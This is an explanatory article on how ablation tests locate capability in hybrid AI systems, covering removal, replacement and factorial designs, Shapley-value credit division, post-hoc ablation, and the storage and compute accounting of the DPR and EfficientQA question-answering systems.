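# Ablation tests for locating capability in hybrid AI systems: the neural core, its adapters, retrieval, search and tools

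## What does it mean to ask where a hybrid system's capability lives?

An ablation test removes or disables one part of an AI system and measures how the system's performance changes. Researchers use these tests to work out which part produces the system's results. This question comes up mostly with hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with other parts, such as a store of documents, a calculator, or a program that selects the network's next input. A hybrid system gets one score, and that score alone doesn't show how much each part contributed.

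Suppose someone asks a question-answering system how many times larger Nigeria's population is than Ghana's. A language model writes a search query, a search engine returns web pages, the model copies two figures from them into a line of Python, and a code interpreter does the division. The system runs this process ten times, and a voting step picks the most common answer. The answer is right, but it is hard to say which part of the system was responsible. The model's training data may hold only old figures, the search engine cannot divide, the interpreter would have divided any two numbers it received, and the voting step has no access to the question.

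### The parts

The language model is this system's neural core, the main trained network without the parts engineers added around it. It reads text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds a token to the text and repeats. Meta's Llama 3 is an example. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters, added to the core or placed at its input or output, that fits the core to a task. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the core's large weight matrices unchanged and adds to them the product of two much thinner matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. A law firm might use an adapter to make a general model draft in the firm's style. The question-answering system has no adapter, though it could have one.

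A retrieval layer is a store of text, facts or vectors outside the core, plus the mechanism that looks things up in it. Many retrieval layers turn the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, as in a chatbot that answers from a company's manuals. In the example, the search engine acts as the retrieval layer, with the web as its store. A search procedure, unlike a search engine, generates and tests many candidate moves, proofs or answers, often with the core suggesting which to try first. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo explored a tree of possible continuations in this way before each move.

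A tool is an outside program, such as the code interpreter, that the core calls by writing a request. The tool's output is then added to the text the core reads. The harness, also called a scaffold or wrapper, is the program that prompts the core, gives it tools, manages its context and determines when to stop. Claude Code, which runs Anthropic's models as programming agents, is a harness. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who prefer "scaffold", also include memory management, self-critique steps and majority voting. By that definition, the example's voting step is part of the harness.

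### From brain surgery to speech recognition

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means cutting tissue away. In the 1820s the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of the brains of living animals, mostly birds, and watched what they could still do. As a pigeon lost its cerebellum, it could still see and hear but became unable to fly, then to walk, and finally to stand. A bird without its cerebral lobes was blind and deaf and no longer moved of its own accord. In *Experimental Researches on the Properties and Functions of the Nervous System* (English version 1831), Flourens concluded that all sensation, instinct and intellect reside only in the cerebral lobes.

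A committee of the French Academy of Sciences, with the naturalist Georges Cuvier as its reporter, accepted the facts but concluded only that complete sight and hearing need the lobes. The birds still righted themselves when laid on their backs and struggled when held, and the committee found it hard to believe they could do so without some sensation. In response, Flourens removed both lobes from a hen and studied her daily for six months. He reported that she walked when pushed and swallowed water poured into her beak but used none of her senses.

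The more damaging objection came from Franz Joseph Gall, the physician who read character from the shape of the skull. *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum* (Eling and Finger, 2019) recounts that he asked how anyone could be certain that the effects of a cut stay within the region cut. He also denied that losing a function after a part is removed shows that the part was solely responsible for it. Gall wrongly took the cerebellum for the organ of the reproductive drive, but his logic was sound, and it applies to software too. Removing the search engine in the example also leaves the core with less text to read, and the harness may behave differently when no results come back.

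Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, is usually credited with bringing the word "ablation" into the field, in a 1974 tutorial on speech understanding systems. These systems, such as the one described in *The Hearsay Speech Understanding System* (Reddy, Erman and colleagues, 1973), combined several kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of sounds, grammar and the subject under discussion. Engineers had designed each component but could not tell how much it contributed to the whole, and removing one was a way to find out. This works only if the remaining system still runs, and many AI programs of the following decade failed without one of their components. In those cases, researchers could replace the component with a deliberately simple one, such as an exhaustive search in place of a sophisticated strategy.

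### Four questions in one

"Where does the capability live?" sounds like one question. It can mean at least four, and the example system shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose it faces 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Configuration | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 80 |
| Without the search engine | 62 |
| Without the code interpreter | 74 |
| Without the voting step (one run only) | 71 |
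| Core alone, one attempt | 50 |
| Without the core | 0 |
| With a different search engine | 79 |
| With a different core of similar general strength | 66 |

One question is whether a part is necessary. The core always is, because the system does nothing without it. For other parts, the answer depends on the task. The system needs its search engine to find yesterday's football results, but not to name the capital of France. Necessity is also only weak evidence that a capability is located in a part, since even a power cable is necessary. Flourens found a small region of the brainstem whose destruction stopped an animal's breathing and killed it almost at once. The animal lost every skill it had, but that is no reason to think the skills were located in that region.

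Whether a part is sufficient alone is a separate question. The core alone gets 50 questions right, and the search engine alone gets none because it returns pages, not answers. Two systems with the same total score can also differ greatly in how well they perform without support. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) gives a made-up pair that both score 80% on recalling facts. One keeps the facts in a very long context window (the text the core can read at once) and falls to 20% when a tester disables the window and comes back a day later. The other uses a retrieval layer and still scores 65% without it. The paper calls the first system's support "contortion" because it inflates the score, and the second's "compensation" because it extends an existing ability. For a customer who will never switch the support off, though, the two systems are equally good at the task.

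A third question is how much a part adds to this particular system. The search engine adds 18 points, because the score drops from 80 to 62 without it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites real figures of this kind from another team's harness. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, the tools added 3.3 percentage points, the middleware 2.2 and long-term memory 5.6, while the system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. Because the parts of a system depend on one another, subtracting scores is not enough to divide the credit among them. In the invented table, the losses from removing the search engine, the interpreter, the voting step and the core add up to 113 points, more than the 80 the whole system scores.

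The size of a component's contribution also depends on which outcome the tester measures. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, ran agents on simulated retail customer service and added a verifier that reviewed each finished job. By design, the verifier could not change how the agent had handled the order, so it had no effect on correctness. But it rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, while also withholding 16 of 92 right ones. A shop that loses money on every wrong refund might value this screening more than several points of accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask testers to state what the support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses.

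Finally, would the skill survive if another part of the same kind replaced this one? In the example, replacing the search engine lowers the score by one point. The system relies heavily on looking things up, but hardly at all on this particular search engine. Replacing the core lowers the score by 14 points even though the new core is about as strong in general, perhaps because someone had tuned the prompts to the old one. Real systems show both patterns. Gundlach and colleagues compared the same models under different harnesses. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, moving from a general-purpose harness to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data work, the specialised harness made models consistently more accurate and cheaper. A harness that works well with one core may therefore not help another, and the only way to find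 out is to swap the cores.

### A model's ability and a system's performance

Every figure in the table measures performance, which is what some configuration did on some questions on one occasion. Testers have to infer ability, which is what the core could do under suitable conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes this distinction from Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression under particular constraints. One of its examples is a test of whether a model can follow a story in which a character believes something false. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the required format but may still give the correct ending a higher probability than the wrong one. It fails if it is scored on its replies, though it may well have the relevant competence.

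Hybrid systems make it harder to infer a model's capability from a score, because the score can improve without any change to the core. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), which studies strong models that build harnesses for weak ones, points out that a system can improve either because the model becomes more capable or because the harness makes the task easier for it. If a harness splits a long problem into short steps and a small model then solves it, the model's weights have not changed, and it is unclear whether the model has gained an ability or had it all along. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, observed that evaluation had become a busy field without anyone examining what it means for a model to have a capability.

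One working definition uses repeated attempts. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) writes *p* for the probability that a model solves a given question in a single attempt. Averaged over all the questions, *p* is the model's accuracy. The probability of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

and the paper treats a question as within the model's reach if *p* exceeds a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01. With *p* = 0.3, ten attempts produce a right answer at least once about 97% of the time. This helps to explain what a voting step does. If the core's wrong answers are scattered and its right answer recurs, a vote can turn a 30% chance into something much more dependable. If the core makes the same mistake half the time, the vote will tend to lock the mistake in. And if *p* is zero, no amount of voting helps.

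The definition gives credit for luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore counts a task as feasible only if the success probability exceeds zero by a sufficient margin. It also calculates that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. A margin of this size works for problems with open-ended answers, but blind guessing would exceed it on a multiple-choice test with four options, where it succeeds a quarter of the time.

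The same reasoning applies to a drop in score after a part is removed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that solves nine tasks out of ten on every attempt. After one kind of change, it solves six on every attempt and never solves the other four. After another, it still solves nine, but each only on some attempts. The pass rate falls in both cases, but only the first change removes the model's ability to solve any of the tasks. When the example system loses its voting step and drops from 80 to 71, the loss is entirely of the second kind for the core, because removing the step leaves the core unchanged.

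### Elicitation

Testers see only performance, so what they can conclude about capability depends on elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model to perform as well as it can. This can involve better prompts, more attempts, turning on a reasoning mode, access to tools, and sometimes further training. Success under good elicitation shows that the system can do the task, but failure under poor elicitation is very weak evidence that it can't. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. Their audit of published evaluations suggests that readers seldom get this description. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether the mode was on.

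The line between eliciting a capability and adding one is unclear, which complicates ablation tests. Asking a model to work step by step seems to bring out an ability it already had, while giving it a search engine supplies facts it may never have had. Further training on a few hundred examples could do either, and finding out which usually takes a separate experiment.

Several groups need different answers to this question. Forecasters want to know whether progress comes from better cores or better harnesses. Gundlach and colleagues found cases where changing the harness made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper, which they equate to roughly two years of falling prices. Safety evaluators have to consider what a model could do with a better harness than theirs. Regulators must decide whether a rule should apply to the model or to the whole system. A buyer mostly cares how the system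 performs in the configuration on offer, but may also need to know whether it will still work after the supplier replaces the core. Researchers want to know which part to improve next.

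## How is an ablation test designed, and what can it show?

In an ablation test, testers can remove a part of the system, replace it with something simpler, scramble it, swap it for a stronger or weaker part of the same kind, or score every combination of the parts. These designs answer different questions, so they can give quite different figures for how much the same system's harness contributes to its performance.

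Suppose a company has a weak core and a strong core, and two harnesses. The plain harness passes each task to the core and returns its answer. The rich harness adds tools, a planning step and a check of the finished work. The company runs all four combinations on 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Plain harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak core | 20 | 30 |
| Strong core | 40 | 80 |

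The best system solves 60 more tasks than the worst.

### Taking a part out

The simplest test takes one part away from the best system. Without the rich harness, the score falls from 80 to 40, a loss of 40. The system cannot run without a core, so the testers replace it with the weak core, and the score falls from 80 to 30, a loss of 50. The two losses add up to 90, although the whole improvement is only 60, because 30 of the tasks gained require both parts. Either change loses those 30 tasks, so the sum counts them twice.

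Starting from the worst system gives the opposite error. The strong core alone adds 20 tasks and the rich harness alone adds 10, which leaves the other 30 unexplained. The rich harness is worth 10 tasks or 40, depending on which system the testers start from. Ablation tables usually start from the full system, which maximizes the measured contribution of parts that help each other.

Removing a part from the full system shows whether the system needs it and how much it adds, but not whether it is sufficient alone. To test that, the testers have to remove everything else. In that test, the strong core under the plain harness solves 40.

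Removing a component can also take away more than the testers intended. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, configurations with the tools averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1, and those without averaged 0.043. But the tool component also contained the command for submitting an answer, so some of the difference may come from agents that had no proper way to submit one, as Liu acknowledges.

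### Putting something simpler or scrambled in its place

Removing a planner takes away its advice, but also shortens the prompt and changes its layout, either of which could affect the score. A replacement control removes only the advice and keeps the prompt's length and layout the same. Zhang and colleagues gave customer-service agents either a written plan for the task or a jumble of words from the shop's policy, with the same word count and format. The real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the jumble, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. Agents given the jumble did 1.89 points better than agents given no added text. If the jumble had hurt performance, the comparison would have overstated the benefit of the plans.

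To test a trained part, testers can keep its architecture and randomise its weights, or keep the weights and shuffle its outputs. If the score doesn't drop, what the part learned in training wasn't helping, though its extra size or the way it mixes the inputs may still have helped. Researchers have tested the language models inside some time-series forecasters this way.

Replacing a sophisticated part with a simple one that works tests whether the sophisticated part is worth having. Suppose the company builds a crude harness that only lets the strong core try again after an error, and this scores 70. The rich harness adds 40 tasks over the plain one, but only 10 over the crude one. Both figures are correct, and a buyer would want to see the comparison with the crude harness.

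The control has to match the tested part in whatever respect might explain the result. Liu suspected that agent components interfere with one another and wanted to rule out prompt length as the cause. Agents with two real components scored 0.198, and agents with meaningless padding of the same length scored 0.031. The padded agents did about as badly as agents with no components, so the comparison shows that padding can't replace a component, but it provides little evidence about whether length causes the interference. A better control would keep a working tool and surround it with padding.

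### Exchanging a part for another of its kind

A swap replaces one part with another of the same kind, as with the search engine in the question-answering system, and tests whether the system keeps the skill. Swapping both the core and a supporting part also shows whether a better supporting part can make up for a weaker core.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTIFoundry*, varied both the cores and the equipment of agents that investigate cyber threats. In the basic setup, an agent searched plain files from a command line, while in the specialised setup it had seven dedicated tools and written instructions for using them. Agents were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and spurious answers. OpenAI's gpt-5.4 rose from 0.610 in the basic setup to 0.829 in the specialised one, and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.470 to 0.745, which is higher than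 gpt-5.4's score in the basic setup.

Here the weaker core gained more, the reverse of the invented example. About half of the difference comes from one task, on which gpt-5.4 scored 0.660 from plain files and Haiku 0.213. Cheng and colleagues attribute the wide spread between models on that task to how many vulnerability records each had memorised. If they are right, the tools supplied facts that the larger model had partly memorised, so better equipment substituted for a better core. A swap with a single core would not have revealed this substitution.

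### Crossing the parts

A full factorial design tests every combination. With two versions of each part, two parts need four runs, five need 32, and ten need 1,024, so few people use this design for large systems. It includes the comparisons needed to judge necessity, sufficiency and contribution together. If the versions are comparable parts of the same kind, it also covers the swap.

Statisticians summarise such a table with two kinds of number. A main effect is the average change a part makes across all settings of the others. In the example, the strong core adds 20 under the plain harness and 50 under the rich one, so its main effect is 35. The rich harness adds 10 and 40, so its main effect is 25. The interaction is the amount by which one part's effect depends on the other:

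interaction = both − core only − harness only + neither = 80 − 40 − 30 + 20 = 30

The formula gives the same answer whether we start with the harness or the core. The rich harness adds 30 more tasks with the strong core than with the weak one, and the strong core adds 30 more with the rich harness than with the plain one. The four scores therefore don't show which part to credit for those 30 tasks.

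The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best system had scored 60 instead of 80. The interaction would still be 10 tasks, but it would disappear if measured in ratios, because the rich harness would multiply either core's score by 1.5. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment interaction* (1990) warned that researchers who transform their data to remove an interaction may hide a relationship of practical use. Checking the scale is therefore worthwhile when someone reports "synergy" between two components.

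*Humains-Junior* (Yaron, Bystritsky and Yaron, 2025) tested fine-tuning and a structured prompt, separately and together, on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to analyse the question and check it against a supplied document before answering. The fine-tuning data came from customer-service and similar conversations in which other models had used the same kind of prompt. On 500 questions, the original model scored 55.0%. The prompt alone raised the score to 58.5%, which was not a statistically significant gain, and fine-tuning alone left it at 55.0%. Using both raised it to 72.7%.

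The interaction is 14.2 points. Treating the four conditions as independent samples gives a rough 95% interval of 6 to 23 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An engineer who tried each change separately on the original model would have rejected both. The changes probably interact because the training taught the model very little beyond how to follow the prompt's procedure, which is useless without the prompt.

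Cheng and colleagues also tested the separate effects of their specialised tools and written instructions, using gpt-5.4. The full system scored 0.829. Without the instructions it scored 0.746, without the tools 0.672, and without either 0.610. They report that the tools and instructions work better together than their separate gains would predict. Averaged over nine tasks, the combined gain does exceed the sum of the separate gains by about 0.02, but the tasks differ widely. On ATD, a task whose answers lie in official cross-references between databases, the tools alone raised the score from 0.317 to 0.600 and the instructions alone raised it to 0.350, while the two together produced a perfect score. Averaged over the other eight tasks, the combined gain is slightly smaller than the sum of the separate gains, so the evidence for synergy depends on ATD.

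The table compares these cases, with the scores from Cheng and colleagues multiplied by 100. ESD is another of their cross-reference tasks.

| Parts crossed | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong core, rich harness (invented) | 20 | 40 | 30 | 80 | +30 |
| Fine-tuning, prompt (Yaron and colleagues) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 72.7 | +14.2 |
| Tools, instructions: all tasks (Cheng and colleagues) | 61.0 | 74.6 | 67.2 | 82.9 | +2.1 |
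| Tools, instructions: ATD task | 31.7 | 60.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 | +36.7 |
| Tools, instructions: ESD task | 42.5 | 97.5 | 50.0 | 95.0 | −10.0 |

### Dividing the credit

People still want one number per part. The usual way to get it is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. Imagine the parts joining the system one at a time, in random order. A part's Shapley value is the average gain at the moment it joins, over all possible orders. For a system of *n* parts, where *v*(*S*) is the score with only the set of parts *S* present, the value of part *i* is

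φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other parts, |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*, and the first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the parts in *S* join before *i*.

Two parts can be added in only two orders. If the strong core is added first, it adds 20 and the harness then adds 40. If the harness is added first, it adds 10 and the core then adds 50. The core's share is the average of 20 and 50, which is 35, and the harness's share is the average of 10 and 40, which is 25. Unlike the raw losses, these shares add up to 60.

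The Shapley values equal the main effects when a system has two parts, but they can differ when it has three or more. For example, if a three-part system scores only when all its parts are present, each main effect is a quarter of the total gain, while each Shapley value is a third.

A simpler calculation gives the same shares. The core adds 20 alone, the harness adds 10 alone, and the Shapley value splits the remaining 30 equally between them, which gives 35 and 25. The equal split follows from four fairness conditions, not from a measurement. The shares must sum to the total, parts that contribute identically must get equal shares, a part that never changes the score must get nothing, and a part's share on two tests combined must equal the sum of its shares on each. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four, so anyone who accepts the conditions must also accept these shares.

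The core's 35 is an average over the orders of assembly, starting from one particular weak core and one particular plain harness. It differs from the 20 that the strong core adds alone and the 50 that the best system would lose without it. It also doesn't mean that 58% of the skill is in the core's weights.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied the method to agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They tested the agents on CapaBench, a set of more than 1,500 tasks, and replaced the model running each module rather than removing the module. Llama 3 8B, a small model, ran all four modules at baseline, and a stronger model then replaced it in every possible subset, for 16 combinations in all. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, success on operating-system tasks rose from 1.0% to 60.8%. Reasoning accounted for 45.8 of the 59.8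 points gained, planning for 7.8, action for 7.1 and reflection for −0.8. In theorem proving with the same model, action accounted for 66.0 points and reasoning for 5.7. The shares also reflect what each task required of each module, so they don't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at reasoning than at action in general.

Yang and colleagues then replaced Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the starting model on a robot task. The shares changed, though the ranking of the tested models stayed mostly the same. The two rankings agreed on 92% of model pairs for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

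They also propose choosing modules by their Shapley values. This worked on some tasks but failed on mathematics, where the chosen combination scored 83.8% and Qwen2.5-32B running all four modules scored 86.6%. The failure isn't surprising, because each Shapley value measures how well a module works alongside Llama and the other modules from its own model, whereas the chosen modules came from different models.

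A deeper objection comes from the geneticist Lewontin (1974), who argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that when causes interact, nobody can say how much of the result each one contributed. If two men both lay bricks for a wall, counting each man's bricks measures their contributions fairly, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Likewise, success on the 30 tasks that need both the strong core and the rich harness can't be divided into a share for each.

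Geneticists tried to avoid the problem by asking how much of the variation in height among individuals, rather than of one individual's height, comes from genes or from environment. Lewontin replied that the answer then depends on which genes and environments happen to be common in the population. The invented example shows the same dependence. The same harness upgrade adds an average of 13 tasks if nine in ten systems on the market use the weak core, but 37 if nine in ten use the strong core.

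He also criticized the practical mistake of taking high heritability to mean that changing the environment would do little. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, a harness share of 25 out of 60 does not limit what a better harness could do.

Shapley values are a rule for dividing a score among parts, not a theory of causes. They can help, for example, in deciding which of many modules to investigate first. But computing them exactly requires the score of every combination of parts. For two parts, those four scores are easier to understand than the two Shapley values and contain more information.

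### What a finished system does without a part

Ablations also differ in whether the rest of the system is retrained after the change. A post-hoc ablation disables part of a finished system and leaves everything else as it was, so the remaining parts run under conditions they weren't trained for. A retrained ablation builds and trains the system again without the part, so the other parts can learn to do its work. If the company trains its strong core specifically for the plain harness and the score reaches 65, the loss from removing the rich harness is 15 instead of 40. The loss of 40 measures how much the present system depends on its rich harness, while the loss of 15 measures how much a system of that kind has to depend on one. Retraining takes little compute for an adapter but a great deal for a large core, so testers often have only the post-hoc figure, as when they switch off the Engram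 memory module in a finished language model.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) show how much a post-hoc test can exaggerate. They built small language models to study global workspace theory, which explains consciousness as information broadcast to many specialised processes. In these models, one module can read who holds each object and another can read where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs the holder's name, which it can get only through a shared broadcast channel.

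He and Wu disabled the channel in three ways. Zero ablation replaces every message with zeros, mean ablation uses the average message for that kind of question, and resample ablation uses a message from another input chosen at random. They also calculated a reference score, the score the best possible predictor would get from the answering module's own memory. One of their four models answered 332 of 512 two-step questions with the channel working, compared with a reference score of 271. It answered 117 with zeros, 115 with the average message and 114 with messages from other inputs.

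A perfect user of the remaining information would therefore have lost 61 answers, but the model lost more than 210, so most of the damage in this model came from the module's inability to use the information it still had. Under every method, all four models fell 98 to 163 answers below the reference, to about the level of guessing among four possible answers. Researchers can rarely calculate such a reference for a real system, so a reader usually can't tell how much of a post-hoc loss comes from this inability.

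The three methods agreed on the two-step questions but not on the easy ones, which need only one module's memory. Replacing the message with zeros or an average changed the scores on easy questions by at most 17 answers in either direction, while replacing it with a message from another input lowered them by 8 to 76. The module can answer easy questions without a message, but a wrong message can still make it answer incorrectly. Zeroing tests whether a part can work without its input, and resampling also tests whether the input influences it, so running only one of them could lead to the wrong conclusion.

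A small loss can also be misleading. In another version, He and Wu added a second route between the modules and zeroed the channel during half of the training, so that either route could carry the information. When they zeroed the channel in the two finished models, the models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512. But when they inserted a message from a different input, 76 and 134 answers changed to exactly what the new message implied, compared with 3 and 2 when they inserted random noise. The models were using the channel even though they could answer almost as accurately without it.

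A large loss also doesn't prove that a task requires the part. In one model, the answering module could read both memories and so had everything it needed to answer alone. The model still lost 75 points when He and Wu cut the channel after training, because training had made it depend on a channel that the task didn't require. Two models of a different design, in which a single module read all the records for a similar two-step task, learned not to use the channel and kept 2,017 of 2,048 answers without it.

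Even a well-run ablation does not show what the removed part was doing. The message about the football might contain the holder's name, which the location module then looks up, or it might contain the finished answer, which the module repeats. Cutting the channel ruins the score in both cases. He and Wu distinguished the two by moving a message from one input to another. In the original input, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They inserted the second input's message into the first. A module that repeats answers should then output "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own memory should output "hospital". The four main models gave the looked-up answer in 97% of cases. Two further models, which differed only in their training data, looked the same under ablation, but one repeated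 answers and the other looked them up.

These are tiny networks in worlds of four people and four places, so the sizes of the effects won't carry over to commercial systems. In those systems too, though, an ablation shows that a part matters to the score, while finding out what the part computes requires intervening on its content.

### Ceilings, floors and small samples

A test that is too easy can't show what a part can do. On the ESD task in the table above, gpt-5.4 scored 0.975 with the tools alone, which left the instructions almost no room to help. That ceiling alone could have produced the negative interaction on this task, so the interaction doesn't show that the instructions and the tools conflict.

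Scores near the floor can also hide a module's effect. Llama solved only 1% of Yang and colleagues' operating-system tasks, so a better planning module could easily have gone unnoticed while the other three modules kept failing. A harmful module would also have gone unnoticed, since the score had almost no room to fall.

Interactions are also harder to detect than main effects. In a two-by-two design with equal samples, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many tasks. Suppose the company had used a separate set of 100 tasks for each of its four systems. The main effects would be uncertain by about 9 points either way, and the 30-point interaction by about 17. Running the same tasks on all four systems usually reduces this uncertainty. *Insensitivity of the analysis of variance to heredity-environment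 interaction* criticised researchers who found no significant interaction and concluded that the causes simply add up, even though their samples were often too small to detect one.

Liu's agents show how unstable a single run can be. In the first run, adding memory to an agent that already had tools lowered its score from 0.284 to 0.180. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the averages were 0.233 without memory and 0.227 with it, which is no real difference. One of Liu's more striking findings also rests on the first run. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tools lowered its score by 0.068, but adding it to one with planning, tools and reflection raised the score by 0.094, from 0.160 to 0.254. Over ten runs, that four-component agent averaged only 0.170. A component may well help in one combination and hurt in another, as the prompt and the fine-tuning of Yaron and colleagues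 suggest in a milder form, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

### How to read an ablation table

- Find out what took the part's place. "Without retrieval" could mean an empty result, random passages or a simple keyword search.
- Check whether anyone retrained the rest of the system. If not, the loss may be larger than a system designed without the part would suffer.
- Look for a row with both parts missing. With two parts, add the two separate losses and subtract the total gain over that row. The remainder is the interaction. A positive number means that the parts help each other, and a negative one that they overlap or that the scores have hit a ceiling.
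- See whether the table covers more than one core and more than one task. An average over tasks can hide a result that comes from only one of them.
- Be suspicious of scores near zero or near the maximum.
- Look for the number of questions, the number of repeated runs and an interval for the difference between two scores. Separate intervals for each score are less useful.
- Ask what else went missing with the part, such as the command for submitting an answer, and whether both versions could spend the same number of tokens.
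- Compare the wording of the conclusion with the design. A loss after removal supports "this system needs the part". "The part does the reasoning" needs a test of what the part computes.

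## How should size and compute be counted?

A fair comparison between two systems requires counting what each one uses. People usually quote the number of parameters in the core, which is easy to state but can mislead. The language model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the number used per token determines how much arithmetic it does for each token.

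A parameter may also take up 32 bits or only 6, so two models with the same parameter count can differ fivefold in storage. A network can run the same layers several times, which adds arithmetic but no parameters. The count also leaves out the components around the core, which make up nearly all of some hybrid systems.

### A ledger

A fuller account has seven lines, and each of them still leaves something out.

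| Line | What to record | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Core weights | Total parameters, parameters active per token, bits per parameter | How many times the network runs for each answer |
| Adapters and embedding tables | The same figures, listed separately | The core they depend on. An embedding table can also be large and still cost little to run, because the network reads one row of it per token |
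| Stored text and index | Bytes on disk | Anything the system fetches from the internet or builds after it starts |
| Code and tools | Bytes of software, and a list of outside services | The work a service does. Calling a search engine takes one line of code |
| Training compute | Operations or GPU-hours in the final run | Failed runs, and the larger models that produced the training data |
| Compute per answer | Tokens, attempts or operations | Memory and waiting time. A token also costs more arithmetic in a large core than in a small one |
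| Money per task | Average price of a task | Development costs and discounts. Prices can also change within months |

Which measure of size or compute matters depends on who is using it. The maker of a phone app worries about bytes on the device, while a company that answers a million questions a day worries about compute per answer. Lawmakers who set thresholds for AI models have mostly chosen training compute.

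### Storage: the case of DPR

DPR (dense passage retrieval), a question-answering system that Facebook researchers published in 2020, searches 21 million passages of Wikipedia. One network turns every passage into a list of 768 numbers in advance. A second does the same for the question, and a third reads the best-matching passages and marks the answer.

*Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Yang and Seo, 2021) estimates the size of the complete DPR system at 77.5 GB. The index of passage vectors takes 61 GB, the text 13 GB, the supporting software 1.4 GB, the retriever's two networks 0.8 GB and the reading network 0.4 GB. (These add up to 76.6 GB, and rounding could explain the difference.) All three networks are versions of BERT-base, a small language model with about 110 million parameters. Describing DPR as a system of 330 million parameters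 would be accurate, but those parameters make up less than 2% of its bytes.

The index is so large because it stores 768 numbers of four bytes each for 21,015,325 passages, or about 65 billion bytes. Yang and Seo reduced all three factors. They trained a classifier to pick the passages most likely to answer a question and kept 1,224,000, or 5.8% of the total. They also shortened each vector to 128 numbers and stored each number in one byte. By this arithmetic, the new index takes about 157 million bytes, roughly a four-hundredth of the original.

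They also replaced the three BERT networks with one smaller network that does all three jobs, then compressed the files and trimmed the supporting software. The final system took up 484.69 MB, 1/160 the size of DPR.

Accuracy here means exact match, the percentage of answers that agree with a reference answer after minor tidying. It fell 2.45 points on the development questions, from 36.78% to 34.33%. Discarding passages lowered accuracy by 2.72 points and saved about 70.5 GB. The shorter vectors and smaller, shared encoder lowered it by another 1.28 points, and merging the retriever with the reader lowered it by 1.11, but a further round of training recovered 2.77 points. Accuracy fell more on the test questions, by about 4 points.

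Yang and Seo could then compare systems of equal size. T5, a Google language model, took up 486.61 MB and scored 18% on the test questions when run closed-book, meaning it answered from its weights alone. The reduced DPR scored 32%. Even a 5.65 GB closed-book T5 reached only 28%. For short factual questions like these, using storage for well-chosen text gave higher accuracy than using it for weights. The parameter count would have hidden this, because most of DPR's knowledge is stored outside its networks.

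### EfficientQA

Yang and Seo entered their small system in EfficientQA, a contest at the NeurIPS 2020 machine learning conference. Teams could store knowledge in any form, including documents, databases and network weights. In the size-limited tracks, each team submitted a Docker image (a package containing a program and all the software it needs), and the organisers counted the image's size on disk, including both stored knowledge and code, as the system's size. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) explains that this avoided confusion about what counts as data, parameters or code.

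The contest had four tracks. One had no size limit, one had a limit of 6 GiB, and one had a limit of 500 MiB. In the fourth, the smallest system that could answer 25% of the questions correctly won. Eighteen teams made 39 submissions. Human raters also judged the leading systems' answers, because exact-match scoring rejects some correct ones, such as "about 930 BCE" where the reference has "around 930 BCE".

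| Track | Leading system | Exact match | Judged definitely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Microsoft, UnitedQA | 54.00% | 65.80% |
| No limit | Facebook, Hybrid | 53.89% | 67.38% |
| 6 GiB | Facebook | 53.33% | 65.18% |
| 500 MiB | University College London and Facebook | 33.44% | 39.40% |
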